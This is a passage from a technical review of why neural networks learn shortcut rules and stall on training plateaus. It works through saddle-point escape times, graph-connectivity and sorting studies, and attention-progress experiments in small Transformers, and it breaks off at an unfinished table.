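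The result shows that the gap between people and networks has not closed. It is weaker evidence that networks ignore arrangement, because a silhouette removes texture, colour and inner detail. A network could fail on silhouettes because its training data contained few similar images.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the preference for texture comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data will not fix it. But convolution alone can't easily explain a gap across 200 networks of many designs. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls the problem structural and not a matter of data, but also gives training on large image collections as the study's leading hypothesis, which would make the data at least part of the problem. Separating the two causes would require an experiment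 that varies the architecture and the training data independently.

### How little word order can be worth

The text counterpart of a BagNet is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not their order. Whether a model needs more than word counts depends on what its training rewards.

Suppose a network has to pick the right caption for a photograph from a thousand candidates. A rule that only matches words to objects goes wrong if another candidate contains the same words in a different order, such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In this hypothetical example, let that happen for one photograph in 10,000, and let the rule be perfect otherwise. It then splits its probability between two captions once in 10,000 cases. Its accuracy is 99.995 per cent, and learning word order would lower its loss by only

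$$\frac{\ln 2}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00007 \text{ nats}.$$

On a test of only such pairs, the same rule would be right half the time. In the random two-symbol Markov chains, by comparison, using the order of the symbols instead of just their counts lowered the loss by 0.083 nats, over a thousand times as much.

Any vision-language model (a network that processes both pictures and text) faces this problem if it learns by matching photographs to captions and the wrong captions come from unrelated photographs. Training a model to predict the next word rewards learning word order more directly.

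### Exact shortcuts to automata

On tasks with exact rules, researchers can construct inputs that separate a shortcut from the intended algorithm. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, machines that move from state to state as they read their input:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after step $t$, $\sigma_t$ is the input symbol and $\delta$ is the transition rule. The chain of permutations in the previous section is one example. A Transformer could imitate the machine by computing one state per layer, but for $T$ symbols it would need $T$ layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than $T$.

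"Shortcut" has a different meaning here, because such a shortcut gives the right answer for every input of length $T$. One general construction combines neighbouring actions in pairs, keeping them in order. Eight actions become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and 1,024 actions take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite-state automaton has a solution whose depth grows only with the logarithm of $T$. For many automata, the depth need not grow at all. The exceptions include automata that can produce every permutation of five elements, unless a long-standing conjecture about computational complexity is false.

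Parity is the simplest case. The state is a single bit that flips whenever the machine reads a 1, so the final state depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Uniform attention computes the proportion of 1s, and a feed-forward network can turn that proportion into the answer. Averaging is part of an exact solution here because the order of the inputs doesn't affect the final state.

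In the same example, a rule can be perfect at one length and fail at another. One 1 among 20 symbols and two 1s among 40 both give a proportion of 0.05, but the first count is odd and the second is even. A network that has memorised the right answer for each proportion at length 20 will therefore get many strings of length 40 wrong. To get them right, it would also have to take the length into account, which it doesn't need to do when all the training strings are the same length.

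In their experiments, shallow Transformers learned shortcuts to many kinds of automata under standard training. These solutions did poorly on data from other distributions, including sequences of unseen length. A solution that works only at its training length is also a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, even if it makes no mistakes at that length. Networks trained to output intermediate states, with an emphasis on recent ones, learned the step-by-step method instead.

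### Judging connections by counting edges

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces a shortcut to particular training examples. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges between some of them. The Transformer received a table $A$ with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. For each pair of nodes, it had to decide whether a path connects them.

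Researchers trained two-layer Transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, where each possible edge had an 8 per cent chance of being present. On new random graphs, the networks got nearly every graph completely right. They got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten nodes with an edge between every pair in a group. Adding layers and trying many training settings didn't help.

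Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a heuristic that predicts a connection between two nodes if both have a high degree, meaning many edges. It works fairly well on the random graphs, where nodes average 1.5 edges and those with several usually belong to the same large cluster. In the two fully connected groups, every node has nine edges, so the heuristic predicts that all 190 pairs are connected and is wrong about the 100 pairs that span the two groups.

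Nine edges per node is also very unusual in the training data, so the networks might have failed on these graphs for other reasons. The chains are stronger evidence, because their nodes have one or two edges each, which is common in training. However, the measure requires all 190 pairs in a graph to be right, and a network that got 95 per cent of pairs right, with independent errors, would almost never achieve that.

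The degree heuristic also can't be all the networks learned. Two nodes joined only to each other have the lowest degree a connected node can have, and a network with nearly perfect scores must handle such cases. The theory is consistent with this. Ye and colleagues prove that, in a simplified Transformer whose weights treat all nodes alike, the weights split into two parts that work side by side. One part follows edges from node to node, while the other ignores the graph's structure and computes overall statistics from the degrees.

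The part that follows edges relies on powers of the table $A$. The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes counts the walks of $k$ steps between them, so it is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ edges connects them (the 1s on the diagonal let a walk stay at a node for a step). An attention layer in the simplified model multiplies three copies of its input, so the first layer turns $A$ into $A^3$ and the second turns $A^3$ into $A^9$. With $L$ layers, the model can follow paths of up to $3^L$ edges. Ye and colleagues prove that no setting with non-negative weights can do better on all graphs.

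The longest path in a chain of ten nodes has nine edges, which is the maximum two layers can handle. Two layers were therefore enough to implement the correct algorithm, at least in the simplified model, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

They attribute the degree heuristic to training graphs with paths too long for the model to follow. If two nodes are 12 edges apart, the edge-following part of a two-layer model gives them a score of zero, even though they are connected. Only the degree heuristic can raise the score, so the gradient strengthens it. On graphs whose paths are all within reach, the edge-following part already finds every connection, so the heuristic adds only false connections between separate clusters, and the gradient weakens it.

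When Ye and colleagues trained networks only on graphs the model had the capacity to solve, leaving out the hardest ones, the edge-following part grew stronger and the networks did better on unfamiliar graphs. Standard Transformers benefited too. The method requires knowing what the model can compute, which is possible for graph connectivity but much harder for a task like answering questions.

### Two ways to sort a list

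In the graph task, the rule the model learned depended on the training data. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) shows that models trained on the same data can also learn two different rules when they start from different random weights.

The researchers trained two-layer Transformers, with one attention head per layer and no position encodings, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. All the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy early in training, which ran for 60,000 steps in total and brought the loss close to zero. They then removed the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the others sorted almost no lists correctly.

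The networks that didn't need the second layer are called single-stage, and those that did are called two-stage. Accuracy on lists of the training length doesn't distinguish them. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed.

The reason is the size of the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. A single-stage network attends most strongly to the next number, but also to somewhat larger ones. This produces a blend of candidates, from which later parts of the network apparently select the right one. Selecting it is harder when the candidates are close together, and single-stage networks can't sort even a short list of consecutive numbers.

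Training almost never punishes this weakness. If a list contains $K$ different numbers drawn from 1 to $N$, and $x$ is one of them (but not $N$), the probability that $x+1$ is also in the list is

$$\frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

This is about 6 per cent for 16 numbers out of 256, 50 per cent for 128, and 100 per cent for all 256. A random list of 16 consists entirely of consecutive numbers about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ draws, and the networks saw about 250 million lists in training.

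In two-stage networks, the first layer usually handles small gaps, and the second takes over as the gaps grow. At medium gaps, the first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the next number, which leaves the second fewer candidates to search. On inputs eight times the training length, the first layer of a two-stage network gave noticeable weight to about 3 tokens, compared with almost 9 in a single-stage network.

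Small differences in the initial weights determined which rule a network learned. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26 per cent of 100 networks became two-stage. Making the second layer's initial weights 30 per cent larger raised this to 100 per cent, and making the first layer's 20 per cent larger reduced it to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights receives larger gradients and learns first. If the first layer solves the task alone, making the second useful would not reduce the error further.

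The simpler rule is not always the shortcut, although the idea of a simplicity bias in training might suggest it is. Among networks of the same architecture trained to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage ones coped better with longer lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones. How well a rule works on new data depends on which inputs it gets wrong and how often they occur there, so the number of layers it uses is a poor guide.

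### How these shortcuts differ from averaging

Some of these rules closely resemble the averaging solution. They differ mainly in how much loss remains. BagNet gives every patch equal weight, and the degree heuristic counts edges regardless of where they lead. The single-stage sorting network blends several candidates, as the permutation network of Forner and colleagues does early in training.

In the pointer example, the same averaging rule removes little of the loss when the blocks are independent and almost all of it when they are highly correlated. Correlation also weakens the push towards the right block, by a factor of a hundred at a correlation of 0.99, so training does little to make the network start using the pointer.

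Longer training is therefore more likely to help a network on a plateau than one that has learned a good shortcut. Many networks eventually leave the plateau by finding the right rule, which lowers their loss a great deal. A good shortcut leaves almost no training loss to reduce. The single-stage sorting networks remained single-stage to the end of training, long after they had reached perfect accuracy.

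Such shortcuts fit the original training data almost as well as the intended rule does, so changing the data can help. In the averaging experiments, averaging already fits the data clearly worse than the intended rule, so the long delay must come from how gradient descent moves from one rule to the other.

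## The case that the averaging solution lies on a flat part of the loss surface

One explanation for the long delay is that the averaging solution lies on a nearly flat part of the loss surface, where gradient descent moves slowly. The output weights quickly learn to use the mean of the blocks, and after that, no small change to any single weight reduces the loss much. The pointer example is simple enough to check this by hand.

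### The gradients in the pointer example

Let the network multiply the attention-weighted mean of the blocks by an adjustable number $v$, so that its output is $v\sum_j \alpha_j x_j$. The weights $\alpha_j$ come from the scores $e_j$ through the softmax. If the pointer picks out block $p$, the loss is

$$s^2\Big[(1 - v\alpha_p)^2 + v^2\sum_{j\neq p}\alpha_j^2\Big].$$

At the start all scores are equal, so every $\alpha_j$ is $1/k$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ is then $-(2s^2/k)(1-v)$, which is $-2s^2/k$ at $v=0$. The scores have zero gradient at $v=0$ because the network multiplies the attention output by $v$. So $v$ changes first, moving toward the averaging solution at $v=1$, where its gradient is zero.

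The scores start to matter as $v$ grows. Raising the right block's score by a small amount $\delta$ raises its weight by $\delta(1/k)(1-1/k)$ and lowers each of the other weights by $\delta/k^2$. Putting these changes into the loss gives a gradient on the right score of

$$-\frac{2}{k}\,s^2 v\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big).$$

This is the gradient in examples with one particular pointer value, and each value occurs in only one example out of $k$. If the network has a separate parameter for the right score under each pointer value, the gradient on that parameter, averaged over all the data, is $k$ times smaller. At $v=1$ it is

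$$-\frac{2}{k^2}\,s^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big),$$

or about $0.094s^2$ in size for four blocks and $0.0005s^2$ for 64.

With 64 blocks, most of the flatness comes from having to learn each of the 64 matches with a separate parameter. If a single parameter set the score of the matching block for all pointer values, every example would contribute to its gradient, which would be $0.375s^2$ for four blocks and $0.031s^2$ for 64.

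So far the surface is only gently sloped at the average. It becomes truly level when the score is a product, as it is in a Transformer, where a query matrix and a key matrix both contribute to it. Suppose the right block's score is $ab$, with two adjustable weights $a$ and $b$, and call the size of the score's gradient $G$. The chain rule multiplies the gradient on $a$ by $b$ and the gradient on $b$ by $a$, so gradient descent in very small steps follows

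$$\frac{da}{dt} = Gb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = Ga.$$

If the weights $a$ and $b$ are both 0, neither changes. The sum $a+b$ grows exponentially at rate $G$, and the difference $a-b$ shrinks at the same rate. The loss therefore falls along the direction $a=b$ and rises along $a=-b$, so the averaging solution is a saddle point, not a local minimum. Gradient descent escapes it unless training starts with exactly $a=-b$.

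Moving away from the averaging solution can still take a long time. Weights that start at a small size $\varepsilon$ reach size 1 after a time of about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/G$, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The table gives these times for $s=1$.

| | $k=4$ | $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time for $v$ to cover 63 per cent of the way to 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Time to leave the average, starting from $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 74 | 14,400 |
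| Time to leave the average, starting from $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ | 147 | 28,700 |

With a step size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the network would need about 7,400 steps to leave the average of four blocks and 1.4 million to leave the average of 64. (The calculation treats $G$ as constant, which is accurate while $a$ and $b$ are small, and they are small for nearly all of that time.)

The loss barely falls for most of the escape. With four blocks and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two weights grow from 0.001 to 0.1 in the first two thirds of the escape time. Their product is then only 0.01, and the loss has fallen by half a per cent. The rest of the growth happens in the last third, so the loss curve looks flat and then drops.

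Part of this argument applies to any attention head. If the head's query and key matrices are both zero, its attention is uniform, and changing only one of them leaves it uniform. Both gradients are therefore zero whatever the task. For small changes to both matrices, reversing the sign of one change reverses the effect on the loss, so if some change lowers the loss, another raises it. The point where both matrices are zero is therefore a saddle point, unless these effects all cancel, in which case the surface there is even flatter. We can't derive an escape time from this general argument, because it depends on $G$, which varies with the task.

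### How escape time depends on the number of small weights

The logarithm makes the starting size surprisingly unimportant. Initial weights a thousand times smaller only double the delay in the table. This depends on there being just two small factors. If $r$ small weights multiply each other and grow together, each one grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other $r-1$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = G\,w^{\,r-1}.$$

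With three factors ($r=3$), growing from $\varepsilon$ to 1 takes time $(1/\varepsilon - 1)/G$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 145 times as long as with two factors.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that this pattern, already known from linear networks, also holds for a broad class of nonlinear ones. They studied fully connected networks in which the weights of the first $r$ layers start at size $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at ordinary size. The time to leave the starting plateau doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, but it grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$ and as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\geq 3$. The total number of layers changes only a constant factor. In simulations with $r$ from 1 to 6, they fitted that constant at one starting size for each $r$, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times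 at the other sizes.

With three or more small layers, the curvature at the saddle point can be zero in every direction. Measuring only the curvature would then fail to find a direction that lowers the loss, although one exists.

The theorem applies to the first plateau, where the network's output is still near zero, not to a later one at an averaging solution. It also requires the target to have some linear correlation with the input, and it doesn't cover attention. Still, it suggests why some Transformer plateaus might last much longer than the two-factor calculation predicts. An induction head, for instance, spans two layers that are each of little use without the other, so more than two small factors may have to grow together. No published theorem derives an escape time for a standard Transformer from this argument.

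Rawal and DeWeese also found that saddle points don't always produce one stage per feature. When the target combined several nonlinear features and the network had a single output, the network began to learn all of them at once during the first escape. The loss falls in separate steps only under further conditions, such as when some features are clearly stronger than others or become useful only after others have been learned.

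### A true local minimum in a one-layer Transformer

The pointer example has no local minimum at the average, but some Transformers get permanently stuck at a simple frequency rule. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved when this can happen in a one-layer model with one attention head and a feed-forward network.

Their data come from a single two-symbol Markov chain. A 0 is followed by a 1 with probability $p$, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability $q$. In the long run, a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of the symbols are 1s. Unlike the random chains of Edelman and colleagues, this chain is the same in every sequence, so the network can store $p$ and $q$ in its weights.

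The theorem has two conditions. The first is $p+q>1$, which means that a 1 is more likely after a 0 than after another 1. The second is weight tying, a common way to save memory by using the same weights to read symbols in and to turn the network's final vector into predictions. When both conditions hold, the loss has a local minimum where the network predicts a 1 with probability $p/(p+q)$, whatever the input. Without weight tying, the same solution is a saddle point.

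A reduced version of the model, which the researchers analysed in a follow-up, shows why tying matters. It has an embedding weight $u$ and a feed-forward weight $w$. The current symbol $x$, which is 0 or 1, affects the prediction only through the term

$$u^2\,(1 + 2w|w|)\,x$$

in the log-odds of a 1. Tying produces the square, since the network multiplies by $u$ on the way in and again on the way out. A square can't be negative. As long as $w$ is above about $-0.71$, the whole coefficient is positive unless $u=0$, and the network can only learn that a 1 makes another 1 more likely.

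One of the experiments uses $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$. The probability of a 1 is then 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1, so the right coefficient is $-\ln 4$, or about $-1.39$. A network with small initial weights can't reach a negative coefficient by a small step. Any growth in $u$ makes its predictions worse, so gradient descent shrinks $u$ to zero, and the network then predicts a 1 with probability 0.385 whatever the input. The loss there is 0.666 nats, compared with 0.619 for the bigram rule. Without weight tying, two separate weights replace $u^2$, and because they can have opposite signs, gradient descent has a downhill path.

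Makkuva and colleagues trained the full one-layer model on this chain. It ended at the frequency rule with weight tying but learned the right probabilities without it. On a chain with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, where $p+q<1$ and each symbol is therefore more likely after itself than after the other, the model learned the right probabilities even with weight tying.

This proof establishes a real local minimum, which most plateau research can't do, but it only weakly supports the idea that averaging is a trap. At the local minimum, the network's output weights are close to zero and a constant bias produces the prediction, so the network isn't averaging its input. The counterpart in the pointer example would be always answering 0. The correct rule doesn't need attention either, because it depends only on the current symbol. In the trained model that found this rule, attention contributed about 1 per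 cent of the vector passed on to the next step. Weight tying creates the trap by restricting signs, while the flatness in the pointer example has a different source.

### Starting weights that lead into the trap

In *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) found all the stationary points of the reduced model and worked out where training ends for every starting point. The model has local minima at $u=0$ both when $p+q<1$ and when $p+q>1$. For $p+q<1$, they lie at $w$ below $-0.71$, and training from ordinary initialisation, with weights close to zero, rarely reaches them. For $p+q>1$, they lie at $w$ above $-0.71$, close to where training normally starts.

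During training in this model, a certain combination of $u$ and $w$ stays constant, and $w$ never changes sign. Each training path therefore follows a curve fixed by its starting values and ends where that curve meets a stationary point. If $p+q>1$ and $w$ starts at zero or above, training always ends at a local minimum. If $w$ starts slightly below zero, such as at $-0.02$, then according to the formula $u$ must start above about 1.75 for training to escape.

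The researchers also found a region of starting weights from which the reduced model reaches the best solution for either kind of chain. They then tried corresponding starting weights in the full one-layer Transformer, again with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$. The model reached the bigram loss from these weights, whereas it learned the frequency rule from the standard random start. The data and architecture were the same in both cases, so the different results came from the starting weights.

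Adding layers also helps, at least on this chain. The plateau that is permanent in one-layer models lasted only a few iterations in models with two or more layers. The loss then dropped from the level of the frequency rule to the lowest value, with or without tying.

In another of their experiments, the next symbol depended on the second-last symbol and not on the last, which made attention essential. An extensive search over training settings found none that moved full-attention models past the frequency rule, regardless of depth or weight tying. When the researchers let a one-layer model attend only to the most recent symbols, it learned the correct rule with windows of up to about 50 positions but failed with 100. Deeper models needed even shorter windows. No theorem covers these failures, so they could be local minima or very long plateaus. The effect of the window is consistent with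 the pointer example, where fewer positions mean a larger gradient on the attention scores.

### Why errors can cancel at a shorter history

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied random Markov chains, where the network has to count symbols in its input. In an $n$-gram chain, the next symbol depends on the previous $n-1$. They proved in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* that the counting rules for shorter histories are near-stationary points, where the gradient goes to zero in a suitable limit. For a trigram chain, these include the unigram and bigram solutions.

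The proof starts from a formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a weight $\theta_i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\big(\hat p_s - p_s\big)\,\frac{\partial \log \hat p_s}{\partial \theta_i}\right],$$

where $\hat p_s$ is the predicted probability of symbol $s$ and $p_s$ the true one. Each prediction error counts in proportion to how strongly the weight affects that prediction.

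On a chain that tends to repeat symbols, a network that uses the unigram rule gives A too little probability after an A and too much after a B. It makes errors on almost every symbol, but they balance out over the whole sequence. If changing a weight affects the prediction in the same way after an A as after a B, the errors cancel in the gradient and training doesn't change the weight. Only a weight whose effect depends on the current symbol could get a nonzero gradient from these errors. More generally, Varre and colleagues show that a network that makes the right predictions for a short history is at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the effects of all its weights depend only on that history.

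They then built such solutions in a simplified two-layer Transformer. The first layer has one head for each step back in the history, and each head copies the symbol at its step. The second layer compares the copied symbols with earlier parts of the sequence and averages what came next after each match. To shorten the history, they set the output of some first-layer heads to zero and removed the second-layer weights that use that output. Turning on only a head has no effect because the second layer ignores it, and turning on only the second-layer weights has no effect because they multiply zeros. The head's output and the second-layer weights therefore act like the two factors in the earlier product $ab$.

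The general theorem is exact only when the sequence length $T$ and the scale $c$ of the attention weights both go to infinity. The first limit makes the counts match the true probabilities, and the second restricts attention to exact matches. The gradient bound is $\sqrt{c}$ times the mean squared error of the counts, plus a term proportional to $T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}$. Varre and colleagues state that the first part shrinks exponentially with $T$, but the mean squared error of a frequency count normally shrinks only as $1/T$. The result still holds, because $\sqrt{c}/T$ also goes to zero when $c$ grows in proportion to $T$, but the surface at realistic lengths may be less flat than an exponential rate would suggest.

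In this model, the unigram solution, which is the averaging solution, is exactly stationary for any sequence length, without taking either limit. It can be written with the second-layer query and key matrices both set to zero. The gradient on each matrix contains the other as a factor, so both gradients are zero. The first-layer weights affect the output only through the product of the two matrices, so their gradients are zero too.

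A zero gradient at these points doesn't determine how long training stays near them. The theorem doesn't describe the curvature there, so it can't distinguish saddle points from local minima, and it doesn't prove that training gets close to them. Varre and colleagues expect curvature or gradient noise to move the network away eventually, but leave the dynamics to later research.

### From one saddle point to the next

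Later papers analyse the whole course of training. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer Transformer whose weights all start at small random values of size $\varepsilon$. In the paper's Markov chain, the next symbol repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise drawn afresh from fixed frequencies, with one symbol common and the others equally rare.

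The network has a first saddle point where all weights are zero. The attention weights have no gradient there, just as the scores have none at $v=0$ in the pointer example. The embeddings and output weights grow, and within a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ they line up along a single direction. Training then approaches a second stationary point, where attention is uniform and the network predicts the symbol frequencies for every input.

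Chen and colleagues proved that this second point is a saddle too. Near it, small changes in the embeddings and output weights die away or stay constant, while the query and key matrices follow

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top}W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top}W_Q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the direction along which the embeddings lined up. These are the equations for $a$ and $b$ with matrices in place of numbers. The rate $c$ is proportional to $\lambda$, which makes sense, because a chain with $\lambda=0$ has no order to learn. The escape again takes a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

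Attention afterwards moves first towards the common symbol, whatever the current symbol is, rather than straight to the right pattern. The embeddings then adjust, and this preference weakens for the rare symbols. If the rare symbols are exactly equally frequent, training reaches a third kind of flat region, where even the usual analysis of small changes shows no way to tell them apart. A small difference $\delta$ between their frequencies lets training escape, at a rate proportional to $\delta$. The proof covers three symbols, one common and two rare. In a simulation with four symbols of frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, the network went through the predicted stages, then repeated a similar cycle for the less common symbols.

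This is the closest theoretical match to the explanation of the pointer example. But the chain is fixed and the proof assumes very long sequences, so the mean of the input is practically the same for every sequence. A network that averages its input would therefore make the same predictions as one that has memorised the frequencies.

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026), the order of the stages depends on how strongly different positions influence the next symbol. That symbol depends on the previous 12, which are divided into three groups of four. The most recent group has the strongest influence and the oldest the weakest. A single-block Transformer with three heads started with uniform attention, then all three heads moved to the strongest group. Later one head switched to the second group, and by the end each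 head attended to a different group.

For their theoretical analysis, the researchers replaced the task with a regression problem in which attention depends only on position. Each head has attention weights and a value matrix. They found that when attention is nearly uniform and the value matrices are near zero, the value matrices start to change at a rate proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of positions, while attention hardly changes. Similarly, in the pointer example, $v$ starts to change at a rate proportional to $1/k$ while the scores hardly change.

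Yüksel and colleagues then analyze a saddle point with a different cause. If the heads start out identical, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so together they can learn only one pattern. The researchers prove that the heads converge to the strongest pattern. If the heads initially differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, they stay close together for a time that grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In simulations, heads with identical starting weights learned the first pattern and never progressed further, and smaller initial differences made learning slower.

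The plateaus in this task are less direct evidence for the averaging explanation than they appear. The heads leave uniform attention early, and the later plateaus occur when their attention is already concentrated on a few positions. The softmax also flattens the loss there, because the effect of a score on its weight is proportional to $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$, which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. A head that attends firmly to one position therefore gets almost no gradient for moving its attention elsewhere. Flat regions are common in Transformer training, and the averaging solution is only one of them.

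### Symmetric data and symmetric weights

Identical heads stay identical because they receive the same gradient. The same can happen with tokens and positions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for tasks in which the input is a list of blocks and the network must predict the next token. These tasks include in-context counting and looking up a token's partner.

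The data are symmetric if consistently renaming the tokens, or shifting the blocks to other positions, gives an equally likely input. If the weights have the same symmetry, so does the gradient averaged over all possible data, and each step of gradient descent therefore keeps the weights symmetric. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, this confines the attention and output weights to 28 dimensions, whatever the size of the model. These dimensions correspond to simple operations such as attending to the previous position.

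Symmetry alone doesn't explain why a network stays at the averaging solution, even though giving every block the same weight is the most symmetric thing it can do. In the pointer example, renumbering the blocks also renumbers the pointer values, so a symmetric table of scores has one value $c$ for the block that matches the pointer and another value $d$ for all the others. The network averages when $c=d$ and reads the pointer when $c$ is much larger than $d$. Both solutions are symmetric, and training can get from one to the other without breaking the symmetry. Similarly, the 28 dimensions that Musat and colleagues describe include a complete induction head.

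Symmetry blocks progress only if the right solution is less symmetric than the current one. This is the case for heads that need to specialise and for the equally rare symbols in the chain of Chen and colleagues. In these cases, small random differences in the starting weights or the data have to grow before the network can improve.

The theorem still helps the flat-surface explanation by justifying the study of a huge network through a few numbers, as the pointer example does with $v$, $a$ and $b$. In an experiment on looking up partners, Musat and colleagues projected the weights back onto only four of the dimensions after every training step, and the network learned much as an unrestricted one did.

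The proof assumes, among other things, that token and position embeddings are perpendicular to each other, that the query and key matrices are merged into a single trainable matrix, and that the value matrices are fixed. Merging the query and key matrices also removes the product that made the averaging solution flat in the pointer example. The proof shows only that a network on the symmetric surface stays there. Networks with ordinary random weights start elsewhere, and although the simulated ones moved towards the surface, nobody has proved that such networks always do.

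### How far the proofs reach

The main objection to this explanation is that the theorems describe networks unlike those used in practice. Most of the models have one or two layers, and the deeper ones are either fully connected networks or Transformers without feed-forward layers. Most also lack layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the vectors inside a Transformer. Several theorems assume infinite data, infinitely long sequences, very small starting weights or infinitely small training steps. A loss surface that is flat under these assumptions could have a substantial slope in a real network, and even a slope that is small in theory can be large enough for gradient descent to follow within an hour of training.

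Simulations partly address the assumption of infinite sequence length. Varre and colleagues trained their simplified model on trigram chains with five symbols and sequences of only 32 symbols, and the loss still fell in steps. At first, both first-layer heads attended uniformly. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous symbol, and finally one of them moved to the symbol before that. A more general attention-only Transformer behaved the same way, and on 4-gram chains the loss plateaued at the levels reached by the shorter counting rules.

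Yüksel and colleagues began with a nearly standard single-block Transformer and removed layer normalisation, residual connections and separate query and key matrices, individually and together. The model still learned in stages, so at least in this task, the simplifications made for the proofs don't create the stages. The experiments also show that stages can occur without the query-key product, since the model still has to learn value matrices along with attention.

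Chen and colleagues trained their one-layer model on two collections of real text, WikiText and TinyStories. Attention first moved to frequent tokens such as "the" and the blank space, and later away from them, as in the theory. But they followed only a handful of tokens in a small model, and this pattern of attention isn't a plateau in the loss, so the result is weak evidence about whether large language models spend time near saddle points.

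The simulations support the theorems most strongly on where training pauses and the order in which the network learns, but they provide less evidence about why it pauses. A network that needs a long time to find the right attention pattern on a gentle slope would pause at the same loss, with the same attention maps, as one on a flat part of the loss surface. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the gradient and curvature during the plateau, as Sahasrabudhe did in the selector task.

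The calculated escape times also assume plain gradient descent, which takes small steps where the gradient is small, but many of the experiments use Adam, which largely compensates for the size of the gradient. Without gradient noise, Adam with a step size of 0.01 would change $a$ and $b$ in the pointer example by about 0.01 at every step, however flat the surface. It would leave the average after roughly a hundred steps with either 4 or 64 blocks, while plain gradient descent takes from thousands to more than a million. With noise, the updates partly cancel, and a weak gradient can take far longer to have an effect. A long plateau under Adam is therefore hard to explain by a small gradient alone. Either the gradient has to be small compared with its noise, or the network has to make several changes that help only in combination.

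## The case that finding the right attention pattern is slow

A second explanation is that most of a Transformer can learn its part of a task quickly, but it has little useful input until attention selects the right tokens, which attention is slow to learn. This can be true whether or not the plateau begins near a saddle point. Researchers can test the explanation by starting a network with the right attention pattern, which should remove the plateau, or with some other part already trained, which should not.

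Gopalani and Hu ran this test on their moving-window sum, the task of copying the first of 16 numbers and then adding each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They trained a Transformer with one layer and one attention head using Adam, with 256 new random sequences at every step so that the network could not memorise examples.

### Hidden progress during the plateau

To produce each sum, the network needs to attend to just two of the input numbers. Gopalani and Hu measured how close it was to doing this with an attention progress measure:

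$$P = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in C}|\pi_{i,j}|}{\sum_{i,j}|\pi_{i,j}|}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of 31 position pairs that the correct pattern uses, and $\pi_{i,j}$ is again the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The formula has absolute values because the model uses linear attention, which skips the softmax and takes the raw scores as weights, so they can be negative and need not add up to 1. If all the weights in the rows that produce outputs were equally large, the measure would be about 0.08.

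The network soon learned to copy the first number. Within about 50 steps, it was also repeating its outputs, with about 80 per cent of them equal to the next one, compared with about 6 per cent in correct answers. The hidden states (the network's internal vectors) at all output positions except the first became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Parallel vectors lead to similar predictions, which explains the repeated outputs.

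Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the attention progress measure rose noticeably, and the repetition and the similarity between hidden states both declined. Then the loss dropped sharply. By the end of training, the progress measure was close to 0.8.

The vectors became parallel in the attention layer, which added nearly the same large vector at every output position. A head that averages its input would have a similar effect, but the attention maps from this stage have no clear pattern, so the shared vector need not be an average. Averaging would also help little here, because the sum of two random numbers modulo 17 is spread almost evenly over the possible answers and the mean of the input is a poor predictor of it.

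### Starting with a finished part

In one set of interventions, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant $c$ from a chosen training step onwards. With $c = 10$ from the start, the network learned faster, and the similarity between hidden states peaked briefly at about 0.6. When they introduced the same multiplier at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately. With $c = 0.5$ or $0.2$, the plateau lasted much longer.

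They also took parts of a fully trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from random weights.

| Parts fixed at their final values | Plateau | Peak similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
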